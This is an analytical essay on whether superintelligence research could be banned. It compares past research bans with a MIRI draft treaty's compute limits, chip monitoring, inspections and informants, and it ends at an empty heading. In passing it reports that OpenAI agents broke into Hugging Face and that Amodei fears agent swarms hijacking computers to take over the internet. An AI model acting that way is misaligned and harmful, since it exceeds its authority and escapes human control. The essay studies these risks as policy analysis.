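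The lack of inspections may also have made cheating more attractive. The United States gave up its own biological weapons in 1969, but many Soviet officials didn't believe it. *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, the Federation of American Scientists' summary of a book by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, partly blames an American disinformation campaign of the late 1960s, which falsely implied that America had a secret programme. Soviet inspectors in American laboratories might have corrected that belief. So verification also matters to honest parties, because they need a way to prove their honesty.

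The treaty did give Britain and the United States a legal basis for pressing Moscow to close the programme once they had the defectors' evidence. But Leitenberg and Zilinskas still call the situation in the former Soviet Union "ambiguous and unsatisfactory", and say Russia may have kept parts of the programme. An AI ban would need a better way to detect cheating, and advocates have proposed inspections and chip tracking for this purpose.

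### Can a government ban an idea?

Scientific ideas are harder to control than factories, which have a fixed location. An idea can spread in a magazine, and someone else can have it independently. In 1939 a handful of physicists asked their colleagues to stop publishing atomic data so that Germany could not use it. According to Time's *Doomsday*, scientists made no comparable attempt to police themselves until the recombinant DNA letter of 1974.

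After the war, Congress made nuclear secrecy compulsory. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, "restricted data" means all data about designing, making or using atomic weapons, producing the nuclear material for them, or using that material to generate energy, unless the government has declassified it. EBSCO explains that such information is "born secret", meaning it is classified from the moment somebody thinks of it, even if that person has never seen an official document.

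Howard Morland, a freelance writer, tested this in 1979 with an article for *The Progressive*, a small monthly magazine, on how a hydrogen bomb works. The editors sent a draft to the Department of Energy and asked it to check the technical details. The department offered to help rewrite the secret parts, but the editors refused, and the government sued.

In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), Judge Robert Warren of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin barred a magazine from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, using an argument that advocates of an AI ban would recognise. He accepted that "one does not build a hydrogen bomb in the basement", but thought the article could help a medium-sized country build one sooner. He reasoned that wrongly silencing the magazine would seriously infringe its rights, but a later court could correct that, whereas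 wrongly allowing publication could result in "thermonuclear annihilation for us all". He based his decision on this "disparity of risk". He also held that the statute was not vague as applied to the case.

The ban on the article lasted six months and nineteen days, according to *The H-Bomb Case*. The defendants argued that other publications had already revealed the key concepts, and the government dropped the case after the information appeared elsewhere. *The Progressive* printed the article in November. No higher court ruled on Warren's decision, so it is a weak precedent for censoring AI research.

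It's also doubtful that the secrecy achieved much. Warren himself pointed out that a hydrogen bomb requires a large and sophisticated industry, and a government can watch for uranium plants much more easily than it can stop people from thinking. Similarly, large stocks of AI chips are hard to hide, but a better training method might fit into a short paper. A ban that depended on keeping the method secret could fail as soon as a second team found it.

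Copying the Atomic Energy Act's definition would also be difficult. It avoids vagueness by covering practically everything about the design of atomic weapons, which is tolerable because few people outside government need that information. A law that covered all data about improving AI would make secret much of what a computer science degree teaches, along with a good deal of the research on making AI safe.

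### Mirror life

Many biological molecules come in left-handed and right-handed forms, like gloves. Life on Earth builds its proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror organism would use the opposite forms. Nobody has made one, but in December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that mirror bacteria might evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants. Immune systems recognise germs partly by the shape of their molecules. The scientists said no one should create mirror bacteria, even with built-in safeguards, without compelling evidence that the danger was not extraordinary. They also asked funders to refuse any project that aimed to create them.

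A ban on mirror life is the closest parallel to a ban on superintelligence. Both would forbid something that doesn't exist yet because a single mistake could be irreversible, and neither would allow it just because a developer promised to contain it. A footnote in the American policy of July 2026 counts creating mirror organisms as dangerous gain-of-function research, but this only stops federal funding. Huxiu reports that, as of September, no government had passed a law against mirror life and scientists disagreed about a ban.

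Researchers can give up mirror life easily because no company sells it. A complete mirror organism is also unusually easy to define, since a chemist can measure the handedness of its molecules. It is harder to decide which of the steps towards one to ban. Mirror-image proteins could make useful drugs, because the body's enzymes struggle to break them down. A mirror ribosome (the part of a cell that assembles proteins) would help to manufacture them, but it would also be a large step towards a mirror bacterium. Legislators could still decide where to draw the line before an industry grows up around this work. They have waited longer with superintelligence, and companies already earn billions from systems that have some of the precursor skills.

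| Research | What the rule banned | How clear the line was | How violations came to light | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Two types of experiment, by voluntary agreement | Clear: scientists could check their own plans | No known violations | Graded safety rules replaced the moratorium after seven months |
| Gain-of-function, 2014–17 | New federal money for making influenza, MERS or SARS viruses more dangerous | Clear about the viruses, less so about what scientists should "anticipate" | Mainly through checks on grants | The pause stopped 21 projects, officials exempted ten, and case-by-case review followed |
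| Gain-of-function, since 2025 | Federal money for work with any of seven outcomes | Vague | Scientists' own declarations, with some audits | Funders suspended 40 projects, and the full policy came more than ten months late |
| Biological weapons, since 1975 | Developing, producing or stockpiling germs and toxins without a peaceful purpose | Clear in principle, but peaceful and military work look alike | Defectors | The Soviet Union cheated for 14 years before an insider exposed it |
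| Nuclear weapon design, since the 1940s | Disclosing restricted data | Clear, because it covers almost everything | *The Progressive* sent its draft to the government | A court blocked the article for six months, until the information appeared elsewhere |
| Mirror life, since 2024 | Creating mirror organisms, so far only through funding rules | Clear for a whole organism, blurred for its parts | Nobody can make one yet | Scientists disagree about a ban, and no country had legislated by September 2026 |

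## How could a ban be enforced, and what if a violation goes unseen?

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union violated it for years. In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which tries to set out a ban on superintelligence that countries could verify. It includes a full draft treaty and a commentary on each article.

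Enforcing a ban would require finding large training runs, which need a lot of chips and electricity, and stopping people from discovering better training methods, which may take only a few chips or a whiteboard. The drafters think both are necessary because better algorithms could make up for a limit on computing, and more computing could make up for a limit on algorithms. They are much more confident about finding large training runs than about stopping the discovery of better methods.

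### The limits and the reasons for them

The United States and China would run the treaty as the first members of an Executive Council, each with a veto. A technical body would handle inspections and adjust the numbers. The drafters want every country to join. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both stopped, the next country would probably need a couple of years.

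The main limits use Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, as a unit of computing power:

| Limit | What happens above it | The drafters' reasons |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP for a training run | The developer needs approval, and inspectors monitor the run | Hobbyists are unlikely to cross it by accident, and models of this size have so far looked harmless |
| 10²³ FLOP of further training for a model older than the treaty | Illegal | Many large models are already public, so nobody can stop people using them, but governments can stop major improvements |
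| 10²⁴ FLOP for a training run | Illegal | It is below the level the drafters expect to be dangerous, which leaves a buffer for better algorithms |
| 16 H100s, or chips of equal power, in one cluster | The chips must go to a monitored facility | They cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many |

Sixteen H100s running at a realistic speed would take 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP, the lowest limit, and two years to reach 10²⁴, the highest. Someone with a lawful, unmonitored cluster could therefore cross the lowest limit fairly easily, but could cross the highest only slowly.

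The highest limit is low by current standards. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art when the drafters were writing, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The drafters count 50 to 100 models that had passed 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. They describe their figures as guesses that need more study. In an August talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) put the chip limit at eight H100s, half the number in the published draft.

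Under the treaty, governments would presume that anyone who trained above the limits without permission aimed to build superintelligence, so nobody would have to prove that aim.

### Finding the chips and watching them

Governments would have 120 days to find every cluster above the chip limit, move it into a declared facility and file a register with locations and serial numbers. They would update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified its destruction. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely, much as companies already use cloud computing.

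The drafters expect registering every cluster to take longer than the 120 days the treaty allows. They expect authorities to register clusters of more than 10,000 H100s on the first day, those above 1,000 by the tenth day, those above 100 by the hundredth, and the rest not until the second year. Most countries with many small clusters would therefore miss the deadline even if they kept to the drafters' timetable.

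Large data centres are hard to hide because they use so much power. An H100 uses about 700 watts, roughly as much as an average American home, so a site with 100,000 of them needs the power supply of a small city. Satellites can detect the transmission lines and the waste heat. Inspectors could also visit aluminium smelters, which use similar amounts of power, to make sure nobody had converted one into a data centre. For smaller sites, investigators would depend more on sales records, interviews with technicians and informants. But sales records miss smuggled chips, and the drafters estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

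Scher and colleagues think clusters of 10,000 chips are probably easy to find, are unsure about clusters of 1,000, and expect detection to become quite difficult below 100. A cluster of 100 H100s could reach the 10²⁴ limit in 117 days. It would cost about $3 million at the drafters' prices, and its chips would draw 70 kilowatts. So a fairly modest organisation could break the treaty's main rule within four months, using a cluster near the smallest size that investigators could expect to find.

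New chips are easier to track. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits on them. Scher guessed in his talk that about three factories make the main processors for nearly all AI chips. Inspectors at those factories could follow every chip to its destination, though China's growing chip industry would complicate this.

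Inspectors would then have to check what the registered chips were doing. Training usually needs chips to exchange a lot of data, while running a finished model needs much less. Connecting groups of chips with slow cables would therefore hamper training but leave existing services mostly unaffected. Inspectors could also rerun a sample of the work an owner had declared and compare the results. If no method gave enough assurance, the owner would have to switch the chips off. Chips that enforce limits on their own use could eventually replace many of these measures, but the drafters think robust versions are two to five years away.

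For a training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer would hand over all the code and give supervised access to the data. An American and a Chinese inspector would both have to approve the run in writing, at the training site. A Brazilian hospital that wanted to train a model in this range could therefore need permission from two foreign governments. The technical body could ease these requirements for medical technology and other work it considered safe, unless either government objected.

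### Inspections, informants and force

A country that suspected a secret data centre could ask for a challenge inspection. If the Executive Council agreed, the host would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. Each country could face up to 20 of these inspections a year.

But the Council decides by consensus, so the United States and China could each block an inspection on its own territory. They are also the two countries best able to run a secret project, so this is perhaps the most serious gap in the draft. The drafters could have followed the Chemical Weapons Convention more closely. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) notes that the convention's members can demand a short-notice inspection of any site and that the host has no right to refuse, though no country has ever used this power.

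The draft relies on spying and informants to detect violations that would otherwise go unseen. Countries would promise not to interfere with each other's satellites and other remote surveillance. The draft would protect anyone who reported a violation in good faith from dismissal and prosecution, and would void any contract that forbade them to speak. Members would also offer informants and their families asylum and safe passage. This would help an engineer who can leave the country, but staff at a closed military laboratory might not be able to.

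The drafters were wary of paying informants, because governments might see payment as rewarding citizens for betraying their country. In his 2026 paper, Scher is more willing to recommend strong incentives. He cites an American programme for reporting securities fraud that gives informants 10–30% of the penalties and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

Countries outside the treaty would have trouble buying AI chips or the machines to make them. Before leaving, a member would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment. If a country tried to build superintelligence anyway, members would normally begin with sanctions, asset restrictions and visa bans. As a last resort, they could sabotage its computers, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. The proposal cites the Stuxnet computer worm, which destroyed Iranian centrifuges,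 and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025.

Any member with "credible evidence" could take such action, and the Council would review it only afterwards. The attacker would have to explain its purpose publicly, limit the harm to civilians and stop once the threat was over. Other members would promise not to retaliate, but a country outside the treaty would not be bound by that promise. Evidence would also be hard to get, because a data centre used to train a new model can look much the same from above as one used to answer customers' questions. The threat of air strikes might deter a small country, but it would be much less credible against the United States or China, which both have nuclear weapons.

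### Research that needs only a few chips

The draft restricts research on training methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It also restricts research on spreading training across many small sites, which would make it harder to find, and on designing and making better AI chips. Members could not fund, host, supervise, teach or publish anything the technical body had prohibited. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, would remain legal if it did not advance general abilities.

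The drafters expect little harm outside AI, but that seems optimistic for chips. Some of the manufacturing processes used for AI chips are also used for smartphone chips, so a ban on improving them could slow progress in phones too.

Scher's colleague Peter Barnett studied the algorithmic innovations behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Scher reports that about half of them needed fewer than eight H100s, or around 10²¹ FLOP. Eight H100s is half the treaty's chip limit, and 10²¹ FLOP is a tenth of the amount of training that would require approval. Scher calls work on this scale "effectively undetectable". A researcher could do similar work today without being noticed by anyone monitoring hardware, and only the separate research ban would make it illegal.

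Researchers who find a promising method in small experiments eventually need more chips to test it, because many ideas that work in small experiments fail in larger ones. If the method still works, they need a large cluster to use it. In monitored facilities, inspectors would read the training code and reject any technique that was not on an approved list, so a secret discovery would be useful mainly to someone who also had a secret data centre.

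Scher lists 28 ways to verify restrictions on research or to make violations less likely. Under some of them, researchers in sensitive fields would register their plans and submit their results for review before publishing them. Companies such as OpenAI could still serve existing models, but auditors could work there permanently. AI tools could also read all the companies' code and report only suspected violations. This would expose fewer trade secrets than human review, but inspectors would need to be sure that the tools had access to everything and made few mistakes.

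Authorities could also watch researchers by interviewing them, tracking where they work and installing monitoring software on their work devices. Some researchers might have to work in secure rooms without their phones. Undercover officers could offer people jobs on fake secret projects to see who accepted. Scher also includes lie detectors, though he notes that scientists have not established that they are reliable for screening.

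The more people governments monitored, the more intrusive this would be. The leading AI companies have roughly 5,000 technical staff, according to Scher and colleagues, and perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier work. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions have at least basic technical knowledge of AI. A government might manage to interview 5,000 people every year, but monitoring millions would mean watching much of the software industry.

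A ban would discourage many people even without surveillance, since most researchers want legal jobs and most investors avoid funding crimes. Scher guesses that effort on frontier research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but he calls this speculative.

In his 2025 talk, he called verifying the research ban one of the "weak points in our current plan" and described his list of methods as a "kitchen sink approach". In the 2026 paper, he is still unsure how easy verification would be and considers secret data centres the hardest problem. He also warns that governments could misuse the methods for political repression or to suppress legitimate research.

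All of this becomes harder if AI systems do the research. Anthropic says Claude already leads about a quarter of its AI research and development, so tracking a few thousand people may soon miss much of the work. Authorities would have to check what models were doing on every relevant cluster, including hidden ones, though monitoring machines would raise fewer objections than monitoring people. Scher also suggests preventing new models from becoming good AI researchers, for example by limiting code to 5% of their training data, but that would make them worse at ordinary programming too.

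### Free speech and academic freedom

American courts would probably examine the ban on publishing and teaching most closely, because the First Amendment protects both. Two cases are especially relevant, but neither settles whether such a ban would be constitutional. No higher court reviewed the *Progressive* ruling on the hydrogen bomb article. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged export rules that limited his ability to publish encryption software. An appeals court sided with him in 1999, then withdrew its opinion. Scher concludes that the constitutional position is still ambiguous.

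Governments generally have more freedom to regulate what people do than what they say, so a law against running certain experiments on AI chips would have a better chance in court than one against explaining an algorithm to students. But a ban limited to experiments would leave out much of what the drafters want to stop, because once someone had published the algorithm, anyone with eight chips could test it.

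Academic freedom has more explicit protection in Europe. Under Article 13 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, scientific research shall be "free of constraint", and Germany's constitution protects research and teaching. But the EU allows limits that are set out in law and proportionate, and German courts can weigh these freedoms against other constitutional values, such as the protection of life. A narrow ban on work that could plausibly lead to human extinction might well survive a legal challenge.

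The draft's flexibility could be a bigger problem than its purpose. In an urgent case, the head of the technical body could immediately change which research is restricted, for up to 30 days without the Executive Council's approval. If national criminal law followed automatically, a doctoral student's lawful project could become a crime overnight. Countries could avoid this by giving researchers time to stop, although the delay would partly defeat the purpose of an emergency change.

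China has also promised, by ratifying the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, to respect the freedom that research requires. But a Chinese court is unlikely to strike down a treaty banning the research once the government has signed it, so China could impose the ban more easily than the United States could. Outsiders would find it harder to check whether China was complying.

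### How a fixed threshold loses force

If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP next year would produce a model as good as one that takes 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP today. DeepSeek-V3 needed about that much, so after one year of progress, a developer could match it without exceeding a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP.

Efficiency improves tenfold in ln 10 ÷ ln *r* years, where *r* is the factor by which it improves each year. That is about 2.1 years if *r* is 3 and about 1.3 years if *r* is 6.

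The drafters use a threefold yearly saving in compute, taken from a 2024 study of language models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two to six, also from a 2024 study, so the two figures may not be independent. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) collects several estimates, including one for image recognition that matches the 2.5-fold yearly saving Aguirre used. For language models, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gets a much higher figure by looking only at the models with the most efficient algorithms. A December 2025 post from the MIRI Technical Governance Team gives a still higher estimate, arguing that "catch-up" progress, meaning the fall in the compute needed to match an existing model, might be 60-fold a year.

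| What the estimate covers | Yearly improvement, with range | Years to a tenfold improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Image recognition | 2.5 (1.4–8) | 2.5 (1.1–6.9) |
| Language models, 2012–2023 | 2.7 (1.8–6.3) | 2.3 (1.2–4.0) |
| Language models with the most efficient algorithms | 9 (3–40) | 1.0 (0.6–2.1) |
| Catching up with an existing model | 60 | 0.6 |

These estimates measure different things, so averaging them would make little sense. The range is wide even within one method. Much of the uncertainty in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* comes from not knowing how much more capable a model becomes with more compute alone. A regulator who expected to have four years before having to cut a limit tenfold might have only seven months.

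Some evidence suggests that a cap would slow this process. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that most of the measured gains in large models came from two changes. The bigger one was the move from an older network design, the LSTM, to the transformer, and the other was the Chinchilla rebalancing of model size and training data. At around 10¹⁵ FLOP, all the improvements tested together reduced the compute needed by a factor of about 7.9. At 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the move to the transformer alone reduced it by an estimated factor of 352. Under a cap, developers could not use gains that appear only above it. But a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP is about 77 times the scale of that second estimate, so it would still leave plenty of room for gains.

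Regulators would also have to keep lowering the chip limit. If three-fold annual improvements continued, it would fall from 16 H100s to about five after one year, and to less than one after three. The drafters doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers, and they think it would be morally undesirable to try. This is their main reason for banning research.

A ban would be especially hard to enforce against sudden breakthroughs. The 2024 study estimated that the transformer alone gave a 7.2-fold saving in compute, equal to nearly two years of progress at the usual rate. A similar invention made in secret could undermine the treaty with very little warning.

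If research effort fell to 10% of its current level and progress slowed in proportion, a tenfold improvement would take about 21 years instead of 2.1. Progress might slow less than that, since a secret government laboratory could recruit some of the best people and use AI for the rest of the work, or it might slow more, since isolated groups couldn't learn from one another. How long the thresholds last therefore depends largely on the research ban, which is the hardest part of the treaty to verify.

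### The violation that nobody sees

Suppose inspectors, spies and informants together have a 30% chance of finding a secret project in any given quarter. The chance that it stays hidden for a year is 0.7⁴, or about 24%. If five groups independently run such projects, the chance that at least one stays hidden for a year is about 75%.

This assumes that every project is equally easy to find, which is probably too optimistic. If half the projects are careless, with a 60% chance of discovery each quarter, and the other half are so careful that nobody will ever find them, the average chance of discovery in the first quarter is still 30%. But after a year 51% of the projects are still hidden, and nearly all of those are the careful ones. The longer inspectors went without finding anything new, the more likely any remaining projects would be to belong to governments that were good at hiding them.

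In a year, 100 hidden H100s could do about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training, and 1,000 could do about 3 × 10²⁵, half as much again as Aguirre's estimate for GPT-4. Neither would be very alarming with today's methods, because companies already sell models trained on that scale. Whether such a project was a disaster would depend on how far the danger was from the treaty's limit. The table shows the chance that a project trains a dangerous model before anyone finds it, with the same 30% chance of discovery each quarter. (The larger cluster would probably be easier to find, which the table ignores.)

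| Training needed for a dangerous model | Time with 100 H100s | Chance of staying hidden | Time with 1,000 H100s | Chance of staying hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times the limit | 8 months | 40% | 3 weeks | 91% |
| 10 times the limit | 3.2 years | 1% | 4 months | 63% |
| 100 times the limit | 32 years | Almost none | 3.2 years | 1% |

A small violation of a compute limit is enough to be dangerous if the danger starts just above the limit, and small violations are the hardest to find. If the danger starts at a hundred times the limit, a violator needs either a large cluster or years of computing without being caught. Better algorithms would shrink this margin because they reduce the compute needed to reach the dangerous level. A hundredfold margin would be gone in 4.2 years if algorithms became three times as efficient each year, and in 2.6 years if they became six times as efficient.

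Regulators can choose the limit, but they don't know where the danger starts and can't change that point. A higher limit would also let people own more unmonitored hardware. Suppose the drafters had chosen Aguirre's cap of 10²⁶ FLOP and kept their rule of thumb that the largest unmonitored cluster should need two years to reach the cap. Anyone could then own up to 1,600 H100s without inspection, and four such owners who secretly pooled their chips could reach 10²⁶ FLOP in six months.

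A low limit hurts the people who obey it. Under the MIRI treaty, companies could not train a new model as large as DeepSeek-V3, and they could make only limited improvements to their existing ones. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, lawful developers would need 4.2 years of progress before a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP could match what 10²⁶ FLOP can achieve today. They couldn't legally do that research either, so the losses would grow for as long as the ban lasted.

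The losses would be much smaller for specialised tools. By Aguirre's comparison, AlphaFold used about 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, a fiftieth of the amount that would require approval. A biologist could train a similar system without approval, provided she used no prohibited methods. The biggest losses would fall on people who rely on general-purpose models getting better, such as programmers, or scientists who want an AI that can read across several fields.

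A regulator could accept a smaller margin if it were better at finding violations. The project with 1,000 H100s that needs ten times the limit has a 63% chance of reaching that amount unseen. Doubling the margin would cut that chance to 40%, while doubling the quarterly chance of discovery to 60% would cut it to 31%. A larger margin would deprive users of more of the benefits of AI, and better detection would probably require many more interviews, inspections and monitored computers.

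An undetected project could damage the treaty if other governments suspected it, even if it came nowhere near superintelligence. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaders might have to weigh the risk of a rival's secret project against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

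## Would a ban work better than slowing or licensing AI?

A government that doubts it could find every secret project may prefer a milder policy than a ban. Many people in the AI industry favour pacing, which means deliberately slowing development without forbidding its goal. Several members of Congress favour licensing instead. Neither policy requires proof that no superintelligence project exists anywhere, but both would let companies keep working towards superintelligence.

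### What the industry means by pacing

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier*. They warned that automated AI research could speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results, and that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing everyone down together.

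Zvi Mowshowitz explains in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the letter asked only for the means to slow AI down later, so people could sign it without thinking that the time had come. CNN's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reported instead that the signatories wanted the government to slow AI down. Some signatories doubted that the time would ever come. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, Danny Sawyer of Google called deliberate pacing extremely difficult and potentially more harmful than helpful, but he preferred having a plan to a panicked response in a crisis.

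An older proposal, Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated pausing*, had a clearer trigger. Developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities and pause whenever a model failed.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants companies to slow down but continue training models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), published in September, he gave two reasons: AI had begun to speed up AI research, and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. He proposed putting outside evaluators inside each company, agreeing on safety standards and speed limits among companies in democracies, and coordinating with authoritarian governments where possible. Amodei thinks even an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce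 the risk, because researchers now have models worth studying. He writes that the models of 2023 were too primitive to teach them much.

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026) outlines possible legislation. Its most concrete rule, summarised in Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days. During that period, a company could not use a much more capable new model to develop the next one, except for safety work. A regulator could extend the period.

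A fixed wait slows a company by a larger proportion as research speeds up. If a company takes six months to produce each generation of models, a 90-day wait extends that to nine. If AI cuts the work to one month, the same wait extends it to four. The company could produce at most about four generations a year, however fast its research became. But the rule would not limit how much each generation improves, and a company could avoid the wait by making a series of improvements, each too small to count as "much more capable". Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI says Amodei's proposals would still let the industry get "dangerously close to the line", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

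Anthropic has also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, which is a real disadvantage for a company in a race. Its lobbying has been less impressive. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) judged a draft bill the company circulated in October to be much weaker than one already before Congress. Charlie Bullock, of the policy group LawAI, suggests writing the bill Amodei describes and seeing whether Anthropic supports it, which would be a fair test.

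### Three bills in Congress

By early December, members of Congress had three serious proposals for regulating frontier models, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each proposal would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones.

| Proposal | Who would test models | Main powers and limits |
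|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Independent organisations | A company would need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Independent organisations | The government could block dangerous models, but would set no binding safety standards |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft (Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models would have to meet government standards, and officials could block release and limit how fast capabilities grow |

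Only MONITOR is a full licensing law, and it requires approval for release, so an internal test like the one that led to the Hugging Face break-in might not need approval. SAFE would also have evaluators test models before a company used them internally.

SAFE would also let CAISI, the federal centre that tests AI models, require "meaningful human oversight" and limit the growth of capabilities. Hashim and colleagues think these powers would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. A licensing law can therefore let a regulator decide when to impose a ban.

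Most of SAFE would take effect 18 months after passage, although the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a system almost immediately. If Congress passed the bill in January 2027, the main rules would begin in July 2028. The dangerous swarm that Amodei fears could arrive before then, by September 2027.

A regulator also needs enough staff to do the reviews. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a rule requiring tests before release constrains companies only as far as CAISI's capacity allows. The workload seems manageable while there are only about five frontier companies. If each released four models a year and each review took three months, five teams could do the work. The reviewers would need to be very good, and the companies could offer them much higher salaries.

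### If people can control superintelligence, and if they can't

The case for each policy depends heavily on whether people could keep a superintelligence under control, which nobody knows.

| Policy | If people can control it | If they can't |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | People wait for its benefits until legislators repeal the law, perhaps long after engineers know how to build it safely | The ban prevents a disaster for as long as every capable country obeys |
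| Pacing | The benefits arrive a little later, and developers have more time to avoid mistakes | The disaster arrives later, unless people use the time to find out and stop |
| Licensing | The benefits arrive once a regulator is satisfied | The regulator prevents a disaster only if it recognises the danger and refuses, and if its powers cover systems that companies use internally |

Miotti argues in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that slowing AI development "would do nothing to mitigate the extinction threat". If nobody can control the system companies are building, finishing it two years later doesn't help.

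He is right if control is impossible, and nearly right if it would take decades to achieve. But he goes too far if researchers only need slightly longer. Suppose superintelligence is three years away, and the research needed to control it could take anything up to six years, with every length equally likely. Researchers then have a 50% chance of finishing in time, and a two-year delay raises it to 83%. If the research could take up to 50 years, the same delay raises the chance only from 6% to 10%, while a 20-year ban would raise it to 46%. (This assumes that the ban itself would not slow the research.)

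If nobody can agree what to do, companies under pacing eventually carry on unless someone stops them, while companies under a ban stay stopped unless legislators change the law. I think this difference matters more than the number of years involved, because the evidence about a new system will probably be ambiguous.

Licensing resembles a ban in that a company cannot proceed without approval. But Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, quoted in Common Dreams, argue that regulators do not know how to judge a model's future dangers, so companies would "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval". A regulator that couldn't tell safe models from dangerous ones could refuse every application, which would make licensing a ban in practice. However, each refusal might cost a company billions, and its lawyers would demand evidence that the regulator doesn't have.

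Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Amodei doesn't explain why he expects to find this out in time. He also wants Amodei to say whether a pause would be desirable if every relevant country joined. Amodei calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable", and his answer would separate his worry about rivals from his belief that AI is worth building anyway.

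### Would a rival state carry on?

Amodei argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Anthropic likewise holds that democracies must lead in developing and deploying AI. A simple game with made-up payoffs helps show when a state should act on this worry about rivals.

Suppose two states each choose whether to race to superintelligence or abstain. If both abstain, each gets 3 points. If one races and keeps control, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. If both race and keep control, each gets 2. If either loses control, both get −10. The risk of losing control is 20% if one state races and 25% if both do.

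The table shows the expected result for a state in each situation. A state that races alone can expect 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 10 = 1.2 points.

| | Rival abstains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State abstains | 3 | −1.2 |
| State races | 1.2 | −1 |

A state does much better by abstaining if its rival abstains, but slightly better by racing if its rival races, because it is already exposed to most of the danger and might as well compete for the prize. If both abstain, neither has a reason to switch on its own. The same is true if both race, even though each would be 4 points better off if they stopped together.

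So each state's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. With these payoffs, abstaining is the better choice if there is more than a 10% chance that the rival will abstain too. But a government that dreads its rival's victory, and values losing the race at −5 instead of 1, should abstain only if it is at least 74% confident that the rival will too.

Verification can replace some of that trust if inspectors would find a rival's project early enough for the state that abstained to start racing before it has lost much. If they would find it only after the rival had won, the state has to rely on the rival's word.

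A state that thinks the risk is tiny faces a different game. The next table assumes that two racers always create a quarter more risk than one.

| Risk with one racer | Best choice if the rival abstains | Best choice if the rival races | Confidence in the rival needed to abstain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Race (3.86 against 3) | Race (1.85 against 0.89) | No amount is enough |
| 10% | Abstain (3 against 2.6) | Race (0.5 against −0.1) | 60% |
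| 20% | Abstain (3 against 1.2) | Race (−1 against −1.2) | 10% |
| 30% | Abstain (3 against −0.2) | Abstain (−2.3 against −2.5) | None |

When the risk is below about 7%, a state does better by racing, whatever its rival does. If one government puts the risk at 1% and the other at 20%, the confident one will race, and the worried one will see this and race too. Inspections alone wouldn't help, because the confident state wouldn't mind its rival knowing. A penalty could help, though. The confident state gains 0.86 points by racing while its rival abstains, so a 50% chance of a 2-point sanction would deter it.

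Miotti's answer to the rivalry argument relies on such penalties. He wants strong countries to ban superintelligence at home, sign agreements with one another, and deter everyone else, partly through Western control of AI chips. Chip controls could work against a country that depends on imports, but less well against China, which is building its own chip industry.

Pacing faces the same problem on a smaller scale. If the American lead is about six months, as MIRI's researchers estimate, American companies that halved their speed would lose it in a year and would delay their own progress by six months. That delay is shorter than the "year or two" that Amodei wants, so he needs China's cooperation or tighter export controls, and he asks for both. Mowshowitz thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei assumes, in which case the United States could wait longer without losing it.

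### Secrecy, lost cures, spare chips and power

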